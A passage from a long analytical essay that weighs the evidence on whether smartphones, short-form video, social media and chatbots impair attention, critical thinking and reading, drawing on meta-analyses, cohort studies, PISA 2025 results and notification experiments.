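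Žnidarič and colleagues suggest that earlier technologies mostly disrupt how people allocate their mental resources, while generative AI may pose a different kind of risk by eroding people's ability to produce ideas and monitor their own thinking. This matches the history student's week, which included interruptions on Monday and outsourced work on Tuesday. But they offer it only as a hypothesis, and the papers in their collection can't test it, because researchers gave attention tests to phone users and critical-thinking questionnaires to chatbot users. If chatbots also harmed attention, or phones also harmed critical thinking, few of these papers would have detected it. A fair test would measure both attention and critical thinking in both groups.

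The review also deliberately searched for negative findings. Žnidarič and colleagues say that this rules out any conclusion about net effects, and that they aimed to describe the upper bound of the risk. The typical study had only about 100 participants, which makes the selection problem worse. In a sample of that size, a correlation has to reach about .20 to be statistically significant by the usual test. If the true correlation is .10, a study will find a significant result only if its estimate is roughly double the true value, and a search for reported harms will pick up these overestimates. The number of papers, 565, therefore reflects how much researchers have worried about harm and is a poor guide to how much harm there is.

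### Short-form video and attention

The most widely quoted figures on short videos come from *Feeds, feelings, and focus* (Nguyen, Walters and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 71 studies with 98,299 participants. People who were more engaged with short videos tended to have poorer attention (r = −.38) and poorer inhibitory control (r = −.41). At r = −.38, about 62 of every 100 people with above-average engagement would have below-average attention.

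However, few of the 71 studies bear on attention. The results on cognition come from only 14 of them, so each correlation rests on at most 14 studies, and most of the 98,299 people took part in research on mental health. Brown (2025) points out in a Reason magazine article, *Study: Short-Form Video Isn't Rotting Your Brain*, that all 14 took place in China. Across the whole review, about half of the studies controlled for any confounder, usually age and gender, and Nguyen and colleagues found that only about 10% controlled for general social media use. A correlation with short videos may therefore partly reflect being online a lot.

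The result also depends on what researchers count as engagement. Brown reports correlations with cognition of −.20 for time spent watching, −.37 for scales of "addiction" (habitual and uncontrollable use), and −.55 for scales of emotional attachment to the apps.

An addiction scale can include questions that measure the outcome being studied. Respondents might be asked whether they have tried and failed to cut down, or whether they keep watching when they should be working. Both questions are about self-control, so a person with poor inhibitory control will score high almost by definition.

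Here is how large the problem could be, with invented numbers. Suppose a scale gives equal weight to viewing time and to difficulty stopping, each measured in standard deviations. Suppose the two are unrelated, viewing time has no connection with inhibitory control, and difficulty stopping correlates with it at −.6. The sum of two unrelated parts has a standard deviation of √2, so the correlation between the whole scale and inhibitory control is:

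r = (0 − 0.6) / √2 ≈ −0.42

That is about the size of the published correlation for inhibitory control, even though this hypothetical example assumes that watching videos has no effect on inhibitory control. *Short video addiction and its impact on cognitive functioning* (Mona, Roshith and colleagues, 2026) has the same difficulty. It reviewed 23 studies of short-video addiction and found that attention and self-control were the most affected.

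Brown argues that if the videos did the damage, the number of hours should matter at least moderately. She finds it more plausible that people with poor self-control become compulsive scrollers. She may be right, but the result for hours could also be weak because people are poor at estimating their own use. In *Associations of adolescent social media use trajectories with spatial and verbal memory*, Nagata, Wong and colleagues (2026) support self-report by citing a correlation of .49 between children's estimates of their own screen time and records from an app on their phones. At that correlation, the estimates and the records shared only about a quarter of their variation.

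Errors of that size hide real connections. If people's mistakes have nothing to do with their attention, the correlation with true viewing time is the observed one divided by the accuracy of the estimates:

−0.20 / 0.49 ≈ −0.41

On that assumption, hours would matter about as much as addiction scores do. But the assumption could easily be wrong. The .49 comes from American children and their phones, not from Chinese viewers of short videos. People who feel scatterbrained may also blame their phones and overestimate their hours, which would exaggerate the connection instead of hiding it. The gap between hours and addiction scores therefore can't show the direction of causation.

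Nguyen and colleagues report that Lin and colleagues (2024) found poorer sustained attention among heavier viewers in a survey, but no significant change in a longer experiment with short videos.

### Following teenagers for two years

Cohort studies, which follow the same people over time, can show whether heavy use came before poor attention. Ra and colleagues (2018) surveyed about 2,600 students aged 15 and 16 in Los Angeles County, none of whom had significant symptoms of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) at the start. According to The Conversation's *Research Check*, the students reported how often they used 14 kinds of digital media, such as texting, streaming and checking social media. They then rated their own symptoms every six months for two years.

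On average across the follow-ups, 4.6% of students who did none of the 14 digital media activities many times a day had ADHD symptoms, compared with 9.5% of those who did seven that often and 10.5% of those who did all 14. Only 51 students did all 14, so the 10.5% represents about five people. 2 Minute Medicine's *ADHD modestly associated with higher frequency of digital media use among teens* gives an odds ratio of 1.10, after adjustment for factors such as depressive symptoms and delinquent behaviour. This means each additional activity went with about 10% higher odds of symptoms, and seven activities with nearly double the odds.

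Ra and colleagues left out students who already had significant symptoms, which reduces the risk of reverse causation but doesn't remove it. They counted students as having symptoms if they reported at least six of the nine in either category, inattention or hyperactivity. A student who started with five was therefore classed as symptom-free and needed only one more to be classed as having symptoms. If restless students also check their phones more, heavy use will appear to come before symptoms, even though the restlessness came first. *Research Check* likewise concluded that the study could not determine the direction of causation.

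The students also reported both their media use and their symptoms, so someone who tends to tick "very often" on questionnaires will appear to have more of both. Žnidarič and colleagues found a related pattern in the wider literature on executive functions, where heavy media use is more strongly associated with the difficulties people report than with their performance on laboratory tasks. The questionnaires may capture everyday failures that don't show up in a quiet laboratory, or they may capture how people see themselves.

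The students as a group also did not get worse. According to *Research Check*, 6.9% of them reported ADHD symptoms in the first six months and 5.9% in the last six. Heavy media use could still have kept some students from improving as much as their classmates.

### Children in the ABCD study

The more recent cohort results come from three analyses of the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, which recruited nearly 12,000 American children at about age ten. Because many of the same children appear in more than one analysis, agreement among the three is weaker confirmation than agreement among separate cohorts would be.

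Jason Nagata and his colleagues published a first analysis of 6,554 of these children in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in October 2025. They grouped the children by how their social media use changed over two years. Education Week (2025) reports that 58% used almost none, 37% were using about an hour more a day by age 13, and 6% were using about three hours more. The middle group scored 1 to 2 points lower than the children who used almost none on tests of reading, memory and vocabulary, and the heaviest users scored up to 4 or 5 points lower, according to epocrates' *Social media use in early adolescence linked to small but significant declines* (2025).

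The companion analysis that Nagata and colleagues published in 2026 reports how widely test scores spread, which helps in interpreting differences in points. The 7,528 children in the analysis listened to a list of 15 words and tried to recall it. They did this five times, for a maximum score of 75. The heaviest users recalled 1.9 fewer words in total than children who used almost no social media, and the middle group recalled 1.4 fewer. The standard deviation was 9.1, so these differences are about 0.21 and 0.15 standard deviations. A difference of 0.21 standard deviations means that the average child who used almost no social media did better than about 58% of the heaviest users.

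Nagata and colleagues adjusted for many factors, including family income, parents' education, other screen time, symptoms of depression and ADHD, and each child's score on the same test two years earlier. Adjusting for earlier scores accounts for children who were already behind at the start. But the researchers measured social media use over the same two years, up to and including the year of the final test. The study therefore can't distinguish a child who began to struggle at eleven and then spent more time online from one whose time online made her struggle.

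If time on social media causes the harm, it is also odd that the heaviest users' extra hours were associated with so little further loss. By age 13, the lightest users averaged 0.1 hours a day, the middle group 0.8 and the heaviest 3.1. The 0.7-hour difference between the lightest and middle groups was associated with a loss of 1.4 words, or about two words per hour. The 2.3-hour difference between the middle and heaviest groups was associated with a further loss of only half a word, or about 0.2 words per hour. The estimate for the heaviest users is imprecise because there were only 417 of them, but even at the pessimistic end of its confidence interval, the further loss would be about 0.6 words per hour.

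One possible reason is that families who let a ten-year-old join Instagram differ from families who don't in ways that income and education don't capture. Nagata and colleagues note that they did not adjust for sleep, nutrition or physical activity. Another possibility is that having an account brings messages and notifications, which interrupt a child whether she spends one hour on the app or three.

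Most of these tests measure memory and language rather than sustained attention. The release on the 2025 analysis, described in Scimex's *Increasing social media use in kids is linked to reduced thinking abilities*, suggests that children who spend more time on social media may spend less on schoolwork. This displacement would explain lower reading and vocabulary scores rather well, without any damage to attention.

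### Testing which came first

Nivins, Mooney, Nigg and Klingberg (2025) used the ABCD data to study attention more directly. They followed 8,324 children for four years from the age of nine or ten, according to Karolinska Institutet's *Using social media may impair children's attention* (2025). The children reported their hours of social media, video games, and television or videos, and parents rated the children's symptoms. This avoids the problem of one person filling in both questionnaires, although parents who are annoyed by a child's phone use may be more likely to rate that child as inattentive.

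Children who used more social media gradually became more inattentive, while those who watched more television or played more games did not. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Social media use linked to rising inattentive ADHD symptoms in children* (2026) gives the coefficient for the growth of inattention with social media use as 0.03, with a standard error of 0.01. An estimate three times its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance, but the researchers call the effect small for any individual. The magazine describes the effect as causal, which an observational study cannot establish.

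To test for reverse causation, researchers in this field check whether a child's social media use at one visit predicts a later rise in inattention, and whether inattention at one visit predicts a later rise in use. Nivins and colleagues found only the first. Torkel Klingberg, one of that study's four authors, and Bruno Sauce conclude in *Social media, not gaming, tied to rising attention problems in teens* (2026) that the association ran in one direction.

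This is better evidence on direction than Ra or Nagata provided, but studies of other cohorts have found different results. Thorell, Burén and colleagues (2022), in *Longitudinal associations between digital media use and ADHD symptoms*, reviewed 28 studies that followed children or adolescents and found support for effects in both directions. The age of the ABCD children may partly explain the difference. A ten-year-old usually needs a parent's permission to open an account, so a restless one can't increase her own use as easily as she could at sixteen.

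A third factor that affects both social media use and attention could also produce a one-way pattern. Suppose that in a child's first year of middle school, her friends all get phones, she starts going to bed later, and her lessons get harder. Her social media use could rise a few months before her parents notice that she has stopped concentrating, and in the test, social media use would then predict later inattention.

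Genes could also explain the association. It remained after Nivins and colleagues adjusted for a polygenic score, which adds up many genetic variants associated with ADHD, but such scores capture only part of what children inherit. Scimex's *Genetics may influence childhood attention issues more than screen time* reports on a study of more than 4,200 children in which genes were involved in most of the observed connection between screen time and attention problems. If that holds for social media too, some of the children in Nivins and colleagues' study would have become less attentive regardless of their social media use.

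Klingberg and Sauce also estimate that if everyone spent one more hour a day on social media, ADHD diagnoses would in theory rise by about 30%. A small effect can produce an increase this large. If attention follows a bell curve and 10% of children fall beyond the line for a diagnosis, moving the whole curve by about 0.16 standard deviations puts 13% beyond it, which is an increase of 30%. Most of the new cases would be children who were already close to the line. Klingberg and Sauce acknowledge that this is a simplification, since diagnoses depend on many other things. The estimate also assumes that the whole association is causal, so it would be lower if genes, friends or school explained part of the association.

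### Different uses of the same screen

In Nivins and colleagues' study, the comparison between social media, games and video matters most for the design argument. All three involve a bright screen, sitting still, and time away from books and sleep. If screens themselves impaired attention, heavy gamers and television viewers should have become less attentive too, but they did not. Klingberg and Sauce think their results rule out both a general effect of screens and the popular idea that all digital media harm attention by delivering "dopamine hits".

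Iacono would welcome this, since it contradicts the view that "screen culture" has a single effect on the mind. But the design argument also implies that certain products should be harmful, and the results fit that part less well. Klingberg and Sauce give YouTube as an example of the video category, and YouTube, like many games companies, also pursues engagement. If optimising for engagement were enough to harm attention, the results should have shown harm from video and games.

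Klingberg and Sauce guess that the difference comes from interruption. A child plays a game in one sitting and concentrates on it, while messages arrive all day, and even wondering whether one has arrived can distract her. That explanation only partly concerns platform design. The study's social media category included Messenger and Snapchat, and a friend's message would interrupt her homework even on a service with no ranking system or advertisers, though the company can decide how prominently to notify her.

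Ra and colleagues' results make the interruption theory harder to accept. According to *Research Check*, texting and chatting online had no association with later ADHD symptoms, though they presumably interrupt teenagers as much as any other phone activity. Playing games with friends also had no association, but playing games alone had one of the strongest, along with checking social media, liking or commenting on posts, and video chatting. Neither the claim that social media is worse than games nor the claim that messages are worse than feeds fits both studies. With 14 activities to compare, some of these differences may be due to chance.

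How activities rank can also depend on the outcome measured. Žnidarič and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Sauce and others that linked television to lower intelligence in children and gaming to larger gains in intelligence over two years. In Nivins and colleagues' data on inattention, television looked as harmless as gaming.

Children also choose their activities. Those who spend their evenings on a strategy game may have concentrated better to begin with, or had fewer friends to message, than those who spend them on Snapchat. Nivins and colleagues could track how each child changed, which removes the effect of differences that stay constant. But a sociable child's life may also change more between ten and fourteen, and tracking each child doesn't remove the effect of that difference.

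The setting in which a product is used can matter more than the product itself. Žnidarič and colleagues cite several studies of young children in which total screen time was weakly or non-significantly associated with intellectual ability after adjustment, while having the television on during family meals consistently predicted lower scores. Since the programmes are the same at dinner as at other times, the lower scores may reflect the conversation that television replaces, or perhaps the kind of family that leaves it on.

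The ABCD data can't isolate the effect of a design feature such as autoplay, because the questionnaire measured only total hours on social media. The data don't distinguish a child who posts drawings from one who watches clip after clip.

### A survey of AI users

The best-known survey on AI and thinking is much further from showing a cause. Michael Gerlich's study of 666 people, *AI Tools in Society*, combined a questionnaire with interviews. Gerlich proposed that AI use affects critical thinking through cognitive offloading. *Cognitive Debt*, an anonymous conference submission, quotes his main correlations as .72 between AI use and offloading, and −.75 between offloading and critical thinking.

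These correlations are extraordinarily large for survey research, and about twice the size of the disputed figures for short video. Their size is a reason for suspicion, because every questionnaire has some random error, which pulls correlations towards zero. If both measures had a reliability of .8, which is respectable, even two identical traits would correlate at only .8. An observed correlation of −.75 would then imply a true correlation of about −.94, which means a researcher could predict almost exactly how well someone thinks from how much she offloads.

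More likely, the questions overlap. PsyPost's *AI tools may weaken critical thinking skills by encouraging cognitive offloading* reports that the survey measured critical thinking partly by self-report and partly by performance. People who say they let technology work things out for them will probably also say they seldom question what they read, and both answers may reflect the same opinion of themselves. Correlations with the performance tests alone would be more informative than correlations with a combined score.

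AI use may lead people to offload their thinking, and offloading may weaken critical thinking, but the same correlations would appear if poor critical thinkers prefer to offload and people who prefer to offload take up chatbots. If offloading accounts for the whole connection, AI use and critical thinking should correlate at .72 × −.75 = −.54 in either case. *Cognitive Debt* acknowledges the reverse possibility but argues that the correlation is hard to ignore. Gerlich tested everyone only once, so he could not separate the two explanations. He also corrected an error in one of the paper's tables (Gerlich, 2025, *Correction*), but that matters less here than the design.

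A study of chatbot users comparable to Nivins and colleagues' would have to test the same people repeatedly over years. None of the 22 AI papers that Žnidarič and colleagues collected does this. A researcher could test a class's unaided writing in September, record how the students use chatbots over the year, and test them again in June. Even then, reverse causation could make a useful tool look harmful, because students who are falling behind have more reason to ask a chatbot for help.

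A researcher surveying students about chatbots would have to decide what to record. Phone researchers mostly ask about hours, but that question would class a history student who spends two minutes getting a summary as a light user, and a classmate who argues with the chatbot as a heavy one. If the classmate later wrote the better essay, the researcher might conclude that chatbots improve students' writing, when the essays actually differed because the classmate had done her own thinking and the history student had left it to the chatbot.

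## National trends in reading and test scores

Writers who think reading is in decline rely heavily on national trends, which compare today's population with earlier ones, whereas surveys compare people who use a technology a lot with people who use it less. The most important recent figures come from the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), a test that the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, gives to fifteen-year-olds every few years. About 760,000 pupils in 91 countries and economies took it in 2025, and the OECD published the results in September 2026.

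### The fall in reading scores

The average reading score in OECD countries fell by 28 points between 2015 and 2025, according to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*. Mathematics scores fell by 22 points and science scores by 7. PISA's scale originally had a standard deviation of 100, so the fall in reading is roughly 0.28 standard deviations. The average pupil of 2025 would have scored higher in reading than about 39% of pupils in 2015.

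The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* warns readers against converting score points into years of learning, but an OECD press release (2026) equates 28 points with about a year and a half of learning. Fifteen-year-olds gain about 20 points a year on average, but the estimates for reading range from 11 points in Serbia to 34 in Scotland. At those rates, 28 points would be two and a half years of learning in Serbia and ten months in Scotland.

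Reading scores peaked around 2012. Internazionale's *Teen reading slumps to worst this century* (2026) gives an average of 501 for that year and 466 for 2025, for a slightly different group of countries. The fall has accelerated. Scores dropped about 3 points from 2015 to 2018, another 11 by 2022 and another 14 by 2025, so half of the 28-point loss since 2015 came in the last three years.

Some countries lost far more than others. The OECD puts the ten-year trend at −64 points in Iceland, −62 in the Netherlands and −55 in Finland, but only −7 in Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and −3 in Singapore. Taiwan gained 14 points and Türkiye 34. Schleicher (2026) reports in *PISA 2025* that scores fell significantly between 2018 and 2025 in 56 of the 74 education systems with comparable data. They rose significantly in only five (Qatar, Brunei, Cambodia, the Philippines and Zambia),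 all of which remain below the OECD average.

### Less attention or less effort

Andreas Schleicher, who directs the OECD's work on education, concludes that the falls in reading "primarily reflect a decline in focus and attention". Some of the results support him. Pupils struggled most with long texts. Between 2018 and 2022, their scores fell most on questions that required them to evaluate a text or combine several pieces of information, and least on questions that asked them to find a single fact. Between 2018 and 2025, the share of answers that were both fast and wrong nearly doubled, to 9%. Scores also fell more in the later parts of the reading test than in the earlier ones.

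However, the OECD's own analysis provides evidence against a decline in stamina. PISA randomly assigns pupils to take reading in the first or second hour. If pupils now tire sooner, reading scores should have fallen more among those who took it second. *Trends in reading scores over three PISA cycles* reports that in most cases they fell more among those who took it first. The paper also examines how many pupils gave the same answer to contradictory statements, such as one about being lonely at school and one about making friends there easily, which pupils often do when they have stopped reading the questions. Fewer pupils did so in 2025 than in 2018.

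Another possibility is that pupils didn't try as hard. PISA doesn't affect their grades, and in most countries they reported making less effort in 2025 than in earlier rounds. Pupils may give the same quick, wrong answer whether they can't follow a long text or don't try to. Offering a randomly chosen half of pupils a reward for correct answers would help to separate the two explanations. The current results are good evidence that pupils read long texts less carefully than they used to, but much weaker evidence that they have lost the ability to read them carefully.

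Much of the decline also seems to start before adolescence. Schleicher finds that most of the falls in PISA followed earlier falls in PIRLS, a reading test for children of nine and ten. Most social media platforms set a minimum age of thirteen. Many younger children get around the limit or watch YouTube on a parent's tablet, but a problem already visible at nine probably has causes besides teenagers' social media use.

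### What pupils said about devices

In the questionnaire that accompanies the test, 28% of pupils in OECD countries said that digital devices distracted their classmates in most or every science lesson, according to the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*. In Japan and Korea, fewer than 10% did. After adjustment for family and school background, pupils who reported frequent distraction had lower science scores in 59 education systems and higher scores in three. Because the question was about classmates, it measures conditions in the classroom more than a pupil's own habits. A teacher who struggles to keep order may both see more phones on desks and teach less science.

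Pupils reported spending about 3.4 hours a day on digital devices for leisure. In the OECD's full report, Secretary-General Mathias Cormann writes that longer screen time has "coincided" with weaker reading. That may be true over the longer term, but reading fell fastest between 2022 and 2025, when the share of pupils who spent more than two hours a day on digital leisure outside school fell by 6 percentage points.

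Schleicher reports that over the same period, the share of pupils who browse social networks for more than an hour a day rose by almost 6 percentage points. This fits Iacono's view that the kind of screen use matters more than the total. But the increase is too small to explain much of the fall by itself. If 6 pupils in every 100 began browsing for more than an hour a day and nobody else changed their use, each of those 6 would have had to lose more than 230 points to lower the average by 14 points. Social media could still explain more of the fall if pupils who were already heavy users increased their use, or if the apps became more distracting. PISA's categories wouldn't reflect a switch from friends' photographs to endless short videos.

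Nearly half of pupils in OECD countries now attend schools that ban phones on the premises, up from 34% in 2022. About 27% of pupils in schools with bans report frequent distraction, compared with 32% in schools with no policy on devices. But countries that expanded bans the most did not have better trends in reading or science. The OECD suggests that countries with weak results may be more likely to introduce bans, which would hide any benefit in this comparison.

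### Chatbots and science scores

PISA 2025 was the first round to ask about AI. In OECD countries, 46% of pupils said they used chatbots at least weekly to help them learn, while 14% said they never or almost never used them for any of the four purposes listed in the questionnaire. The OECD compared these answers with science scores because science was the main subject of the 2025 test.

Scores varied with what pupils used chatbots for. Those who never used one to summarise a text, research a new topic or draft an assignment scored about 20 points higher on average than those who did. The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026) reports a wider gap for drafting, with averages of 509 for pupils who never or almost never drafted with AI and 481 for those who did so almost every day.

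The pattern was different for pupils who used chatbots more generally "to help me learn". After adjustment for family background, weekly users scored about the same as non-users. Daily users scored lower, but so did pupils who used a chatbot once or twice a month or less. For summarising and research, moderate users also scored higher than rare and daily users, but lower than non-users.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each use of a chatbot does a little harm, because rare users should then do better than weekly users. More likely, the groups consist of different kinds of pupils. Perhaps conscientious pupils who study every week also ask a chatbot questions every week, while pupils who use one twice a year do so the night before a deadline.

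The OECD states that its results "do not necessarily imply a negative impact of AI use on science performance". Struggling pupils may turn to chatbots more, and researchers can't check this because PISA has no earlier scores for the same pupils. Family background is less likely to explain why non-users score higher, because they tend to come from poorer homes, which would normally lower their scores. Some newspapers reported a causal effect despite the OECD's warning. In *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down*, Hong (2026) wrote that the OECD had found that AI "has led to" a decline in skills, but quoted the warning a few paragraphs later.

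The national averages give another reason for doubt. Most pupils who took the 2022 test did so before ChatGPT's release that November. If half of all pupils had since used chatbots for specific tasks and lost 20 points each as a result, the average science score would have fallen by 10 points from 2022. It barely changed. Some other large influence could have raised science scores and hidden the damage, but it would have to be one that didn't do the same for reading and mathematics.

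The gap also varies by country. Pupils who drafted with chatbots at least weekly scored 29 points lower in Canada and 36 lower in New Zealand, but 24 points higher in Thailand and 21 higher in Macao. Chatbots may help in some school systems and hurt in others, or the kinds of pupils who use them may differ by country. The questionnaire records little about what pupils did with the answers, so the history student who hands in a chatbot's summary would tick the same box as a classmate who compares it with her own.

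### Reading for pleasure

PISA measures how well teenagers can read a text they are given. The best American evidence on whether people choose to read comes from the American Time Use Survey, in which people describe everything they did over the previous 24 hours. In *The decline in reading for pleasure over 20 years*, Bone, Bu and colleagues (2025) analysed the diaries of 236,270 people aged 15 and over. The share who read for pleasure on an average day fell from 28% in 2004 to 16% in 2023, counting magazines, newspapers, e-readers and audiobooks as well as printed books.

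Average reading time among those who still read rose from 83 minutes a day in 2003 to 97 in 2023. Across the whole population, including people who didn't read, it fell from 23 minutes in 2004 to 16 in 2023. The number of daily readers fell by about 43%, but total reading time fell by only about 30%. The longer average among readers doesn't rule out a general decline in the ability to concentrate, although such a decline might be expected to make readers give up sooner. The people who stopped reading were probably the least keen, so their departure would raise the average even if nobody read for longer.

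Bone and colleagues mention displacement by digital media as a possible explanation but did not test it. The age pattern also fits poorly with the idea that phones caused the decline. From 2003 to 2018, reading time fell in every American age group except those aged 15 to 19 and 20 to 24, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Time Spent Reading*. In Canada, *Sedentary behaviour surveillance in Canada* found that between 1986 and 2015 daily leisure reading fell by about 18 minutes among people aged 50 to 64 and 12 minutes among those over 64, but hardly at all among younger people. Young people were presumably the heaviest users of social media in those years, but they also read so little that their reading time had little room to fall. In 2018, Americans under 55 read for less than ten minutes a day on average, while those aged 65 and over read for more than 36.

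### Adult literacy and time on one screen

The OECD's latest Survey of Adult Skills, published in December 2024, tested people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies. Over roughly a decade, literacy rose significantly in Finland and Denmark and stayed flat or fell everywhere else. Yet those two countries had some of the larger falls in teenagers' reading scores. These results don't contradict each other, because most of the adults had left school before smartphones existed. But Finnish adults have the same apps as Finnish teenagers. If social media feeds reduced the reading ability of everyone who used them, Finnish adults' scores should not have risen unless something else more than offset the effect.

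Gloria Mark's figures cover a different kind of behaviour, how long people stay on one screen before switching. Iacono cites her averages of two and a half minutes in 2004 and 47 seconds by 2016, and her book *Attention Span* also gives an average of about 75 seconds for 2012. The measurements come mostly from office workers at their computers. In 2004, researchers followed the workers with stopwatches, while the later studies used software that logged every change of window. Software records brief switches that an observer would miss, so part of the fall may come from the change of method.

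The figures also count any change of screen as a switch. Someone who moves between a spreadsheet and the report she is writing about it may switch every forty seconds while concentrating on one task all morning. A drop in the average time between switches shows that people are changing screens more often, but not necessarily that they are more distracted.

Mark also disagrees with Iacono about how deliberate the harm was. In *The billion-person experiment*, she describes lost focus and compulsive checking as unintended consequences of digital media. She argues that companies test whether people can use a product but rarely study how it affects them over months or years.

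### Which declines came first

A technology cannot have started a decline that began before it existed. Apple released the iPhone in 2007, TikTok launched outside China in 2017, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

| Decline | When it began | What it predates |
|---|---|---|
| Reading for pleasure in the United States | By the 1940s | Smartphones, short-form video and ChatGPT |
| Reading scores in Scotland | Between 2000 and 2006 | Smartphones, short-form video and ChatGPT |
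| Office workers' time on one screen | Between 2004 and 2012 | Short-form video and ChatGPT |
| Average reading scores in OECD countries | After about 2012 | Short-form video and ChatGPT |
| Average mathematics scores in OECD countries | After 2018 | ChatGPT |

The long decline in reading for pleasure is the clearest example of a trend that began before social media. Bone and colleagues cite earlier evidence that it was already under way in the 1940s, so radio, film and television had all taken time from books before social media existed. In Scotland, the average reading score fell from 526 in 2000 to 488 in 2025, according to the Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2025*, but the 2025 score was not significantly different from the 2006 score. Most of the loss had therefore happened before the first iPhone went on sale. Scores were significantly higher in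 2012 and 2018 than in 2025, though, so they had partly recovered before falling again, and phones could have helped to cause the second fall.

The OECD average fits the case against phones better, because it began to fall just as smartphones were becoming common among teenagers. But the decline began too early for TikTok to have caused it, and ChatGPT can't have caused any decline before the 2022 test.

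A technology can worsen a decline that began before it. The OECD average fell by about 1 point a year from 2015 to 2018, nearly 3 a year from 2018 to 2022, and almost 5 a year after that. Short videos could have contributed to the first acceleration and chatbots to the second. The pandemic could have contributed to both, if its effects on attendance and habits lasted.

### The dispute over a reading crisis

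In 2026 James Marriott turned his essay on the "post-literate society" into a book, *The New Dark Ages*. In a review for the New Republic, *Reading Is Not Dying* (2026), the journalist Osita Nwanevu argues that Marriott misleads readers about the state of reading and the threats new technologies pose to it, and that reports of a literacy crisis rest on a misunderstanding of how people read today.

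Those who see a crisis have strong data on frequent reading. Besides the time-use diaries and PISA, they can cite Monitoring the Future, a long-running American survey. Bone and colleagues report that the share of its 17- and 18-year-old respondents who read a book or magazine every day fell from 60% in the late 1970s to 16% in 2016.

Sceptics can answer with Pew Research Center surveys, in which the share of American adults who said they had read at least one book in the past year stayed at about 75% between 2011 and 2021. They can also point to young Americans' reading time, which was flat after 2003, and to printed book sales, which rose during and after the pandemic.

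Most of these results are compatible because they measure different things. A woman who used to read every night and now reads only two novels on holiday adds very little to the time-use figures, but she still counts as a reader in Pew's survey. People may also exaggerate when asked whether they have read a book this year, since many feel that they should have. The evidence for a decline in regular reading is therefore better than the evidence against it. But the decline falls far short of a post-literate society, since most people still read books and the average fifteen-year-old's test score has fallen by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

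Others accept the decline but dispute the cause. The education writer Carl Hendrick blames schools that teach reading as a set of general skills, such as finding the main idea, and neglect the knowledge pupils need to understand a text. Hendrick (2026) argues in *The Great Reading Recession* that if screens were responsible, Singapore should not have both very high smartphone ownership and the world's highest reading scores. He attributes England's steady results to reforms that introduced systematic phonics and a knowledge-rich curriculum.

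He confuses the level of Singapore's scores with the change in them. Singapore could have had even higher scores without phones, and its reading score fell by 8 points between 2022 and 2025. England is a better example. Education Week's *Reading Ability Craters on PISA International Exam* (2026) contrasts the United Kingdom's flat reading score since 2022 with falls in Australia, Canada and Ireland, where teenagers use the same apps in the same language. This suggests that a country can avoid a decline without giving up smartphones.

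A difference between the trends in England's and Ireland's test scores doesn't show that smartphones did no harm. Suppose social media feeds lowered pupils' scores by 15 points in both countries, and better teaching raised English pupils' scores by 15 points over the same period. England's scores would stay flat and Ireland's would fall by 15 points. The difference would equal the benefit of better teaching, but it wouldn't reveal the harm from feeds, because that harm was the same in both countries.

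### Why the trends cannot identify a cause

Every comparison between countries has the same problem, because TikTok, YouTube and ChatGPT reached most wealthy countries at nearly the same time. Their effects would appear mainly as a fall shared by those countries, combined with the effects of anything else that changed everywhere. The four PISA rounds since 2015 give only three changes in the average, and there are at least five possible causes: platforms, AI, schooling, the pandemic and changes in who takes the test. Many combinations of these would fit the scores equally well. For example, platforms could account for 10 points of the 14-point fall since 2022 and missed schooling for 4, or the reverse.

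The OECD found no simple relationship between the length of school closures and later reading scores, even though the pandemic's effects should be easier to find because it differed more between countries. Sweden did not close its schools in the spring of 2020, but its reading score fell by 21 points between 2022 and 2025. Costa Rica closed its schools for about 20 weeks and had no significant change over the same three years. Between 2022 and 2025, reading scores fell by 20 points among advantaged pupils and only 4 among disadvantaged ones. This also doesn't fit the usual account of lost schooling, since poorer pupils probably had the least help at home during closures.

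School closures may not have been the main way the pandemic affected learning. The share of nine- and ten-year-olds who missed school at least once every two weeks rose from 10.7% in 2019 to 14.8% in 2023. Teachers in lower secondary schools said they spent 16% of lesson time keeping order in 2024, up from 13% in 2018. Phones could have contributed to both trends or to neither.

Correlations between countries' trends don't establish what caused reading scores to fall. Scores fell more in countries where more pupils reported threats from other pupils (r = −.63), but few people would conclude from this strong correlation that bullying caused most of the worldwide decline. Because the survey has dozens of questions and covers only a few dozen countries, some strong correlations will appear by chance. Others will reflect wider problems in a school system.

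Changes in who takes the test are less of a concern for the average than for individual countries. The OECD found that changes in the student population did not explain the overall decline. But the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and Norway all missed at least one of PISA's sampling standards in 2025. If weaker pupils were more likely to be absent, those countries' published scores are too high. The American decline could then be larger than the comparatively small one reported, and the Dutch decline could be even larger than reported.

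## Laboratory experiments on distraction, short video and screen reading

Researchers can't use national trends to separate the effects of phones from those of everything else that changed after 2012. Experiments can isolate these effects because researchers decide at random who hears a notification or watches a string of short videos, then give everyone the same test. But most of these experiments last only one laboratory visit.

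### Notifications during a task

In *The attentional cost of receiving a cell phone notification*, Stothart, Mitchum and Yehnert (2015) tested whether a notification distracts people who ignore it. They gave more than 150 students a test of sustained attention, according to Benton's *Push Notifications Are as Distracting as Phone Calls*. During the test, some students received calls on their own phones, others received text messages, and a control group received nothing, according to Colby College. Although nobody answered or checked their phone, the students who received calls or texts did worse than the control group, and the drop in performance was comparable to that caused by actively using a phone. Stothart and colleagues suggest that a notification makes people think about things unrelated to the task, such as who is trying to reach them.

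Part of the effect may come from any sudden noise, since the control group heard nothing. Johnson, Mahoney and Halvorson (2020), in *Cell Phones Notifications Are Less Distracting Than a Buzzer*, played both sounds to the same people during a sustained attention task, and the buzzer distracted them more. This gives some reason to doubt that phones have a special hold on attention, although in daily life people hear phones far more often than buzzers.

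The disruption is also brief. Dolan (2026), in *New psychology research reveals the cognitive cost of smartphone notifications*, reports an estimate of about seven seconds per notification. If ten arrived while the history student read for half an hour, they would take up 70 seconds, or about 4% of her reading time. She would probably lose more than that, because she may have to go back to the start of a paragraph. She would lose much more if she picked up the phone. *Mobile multitasking in learning* (2025), a meta-analysis of experiments on phone distraction, reports effects of g = −0.65 on immediate recall and −0.70 on recall of lectures. (Hedges' g is d with a small correction for sample size.) At −0.70, about 76% of undistracted students remember more than the average distracted student.

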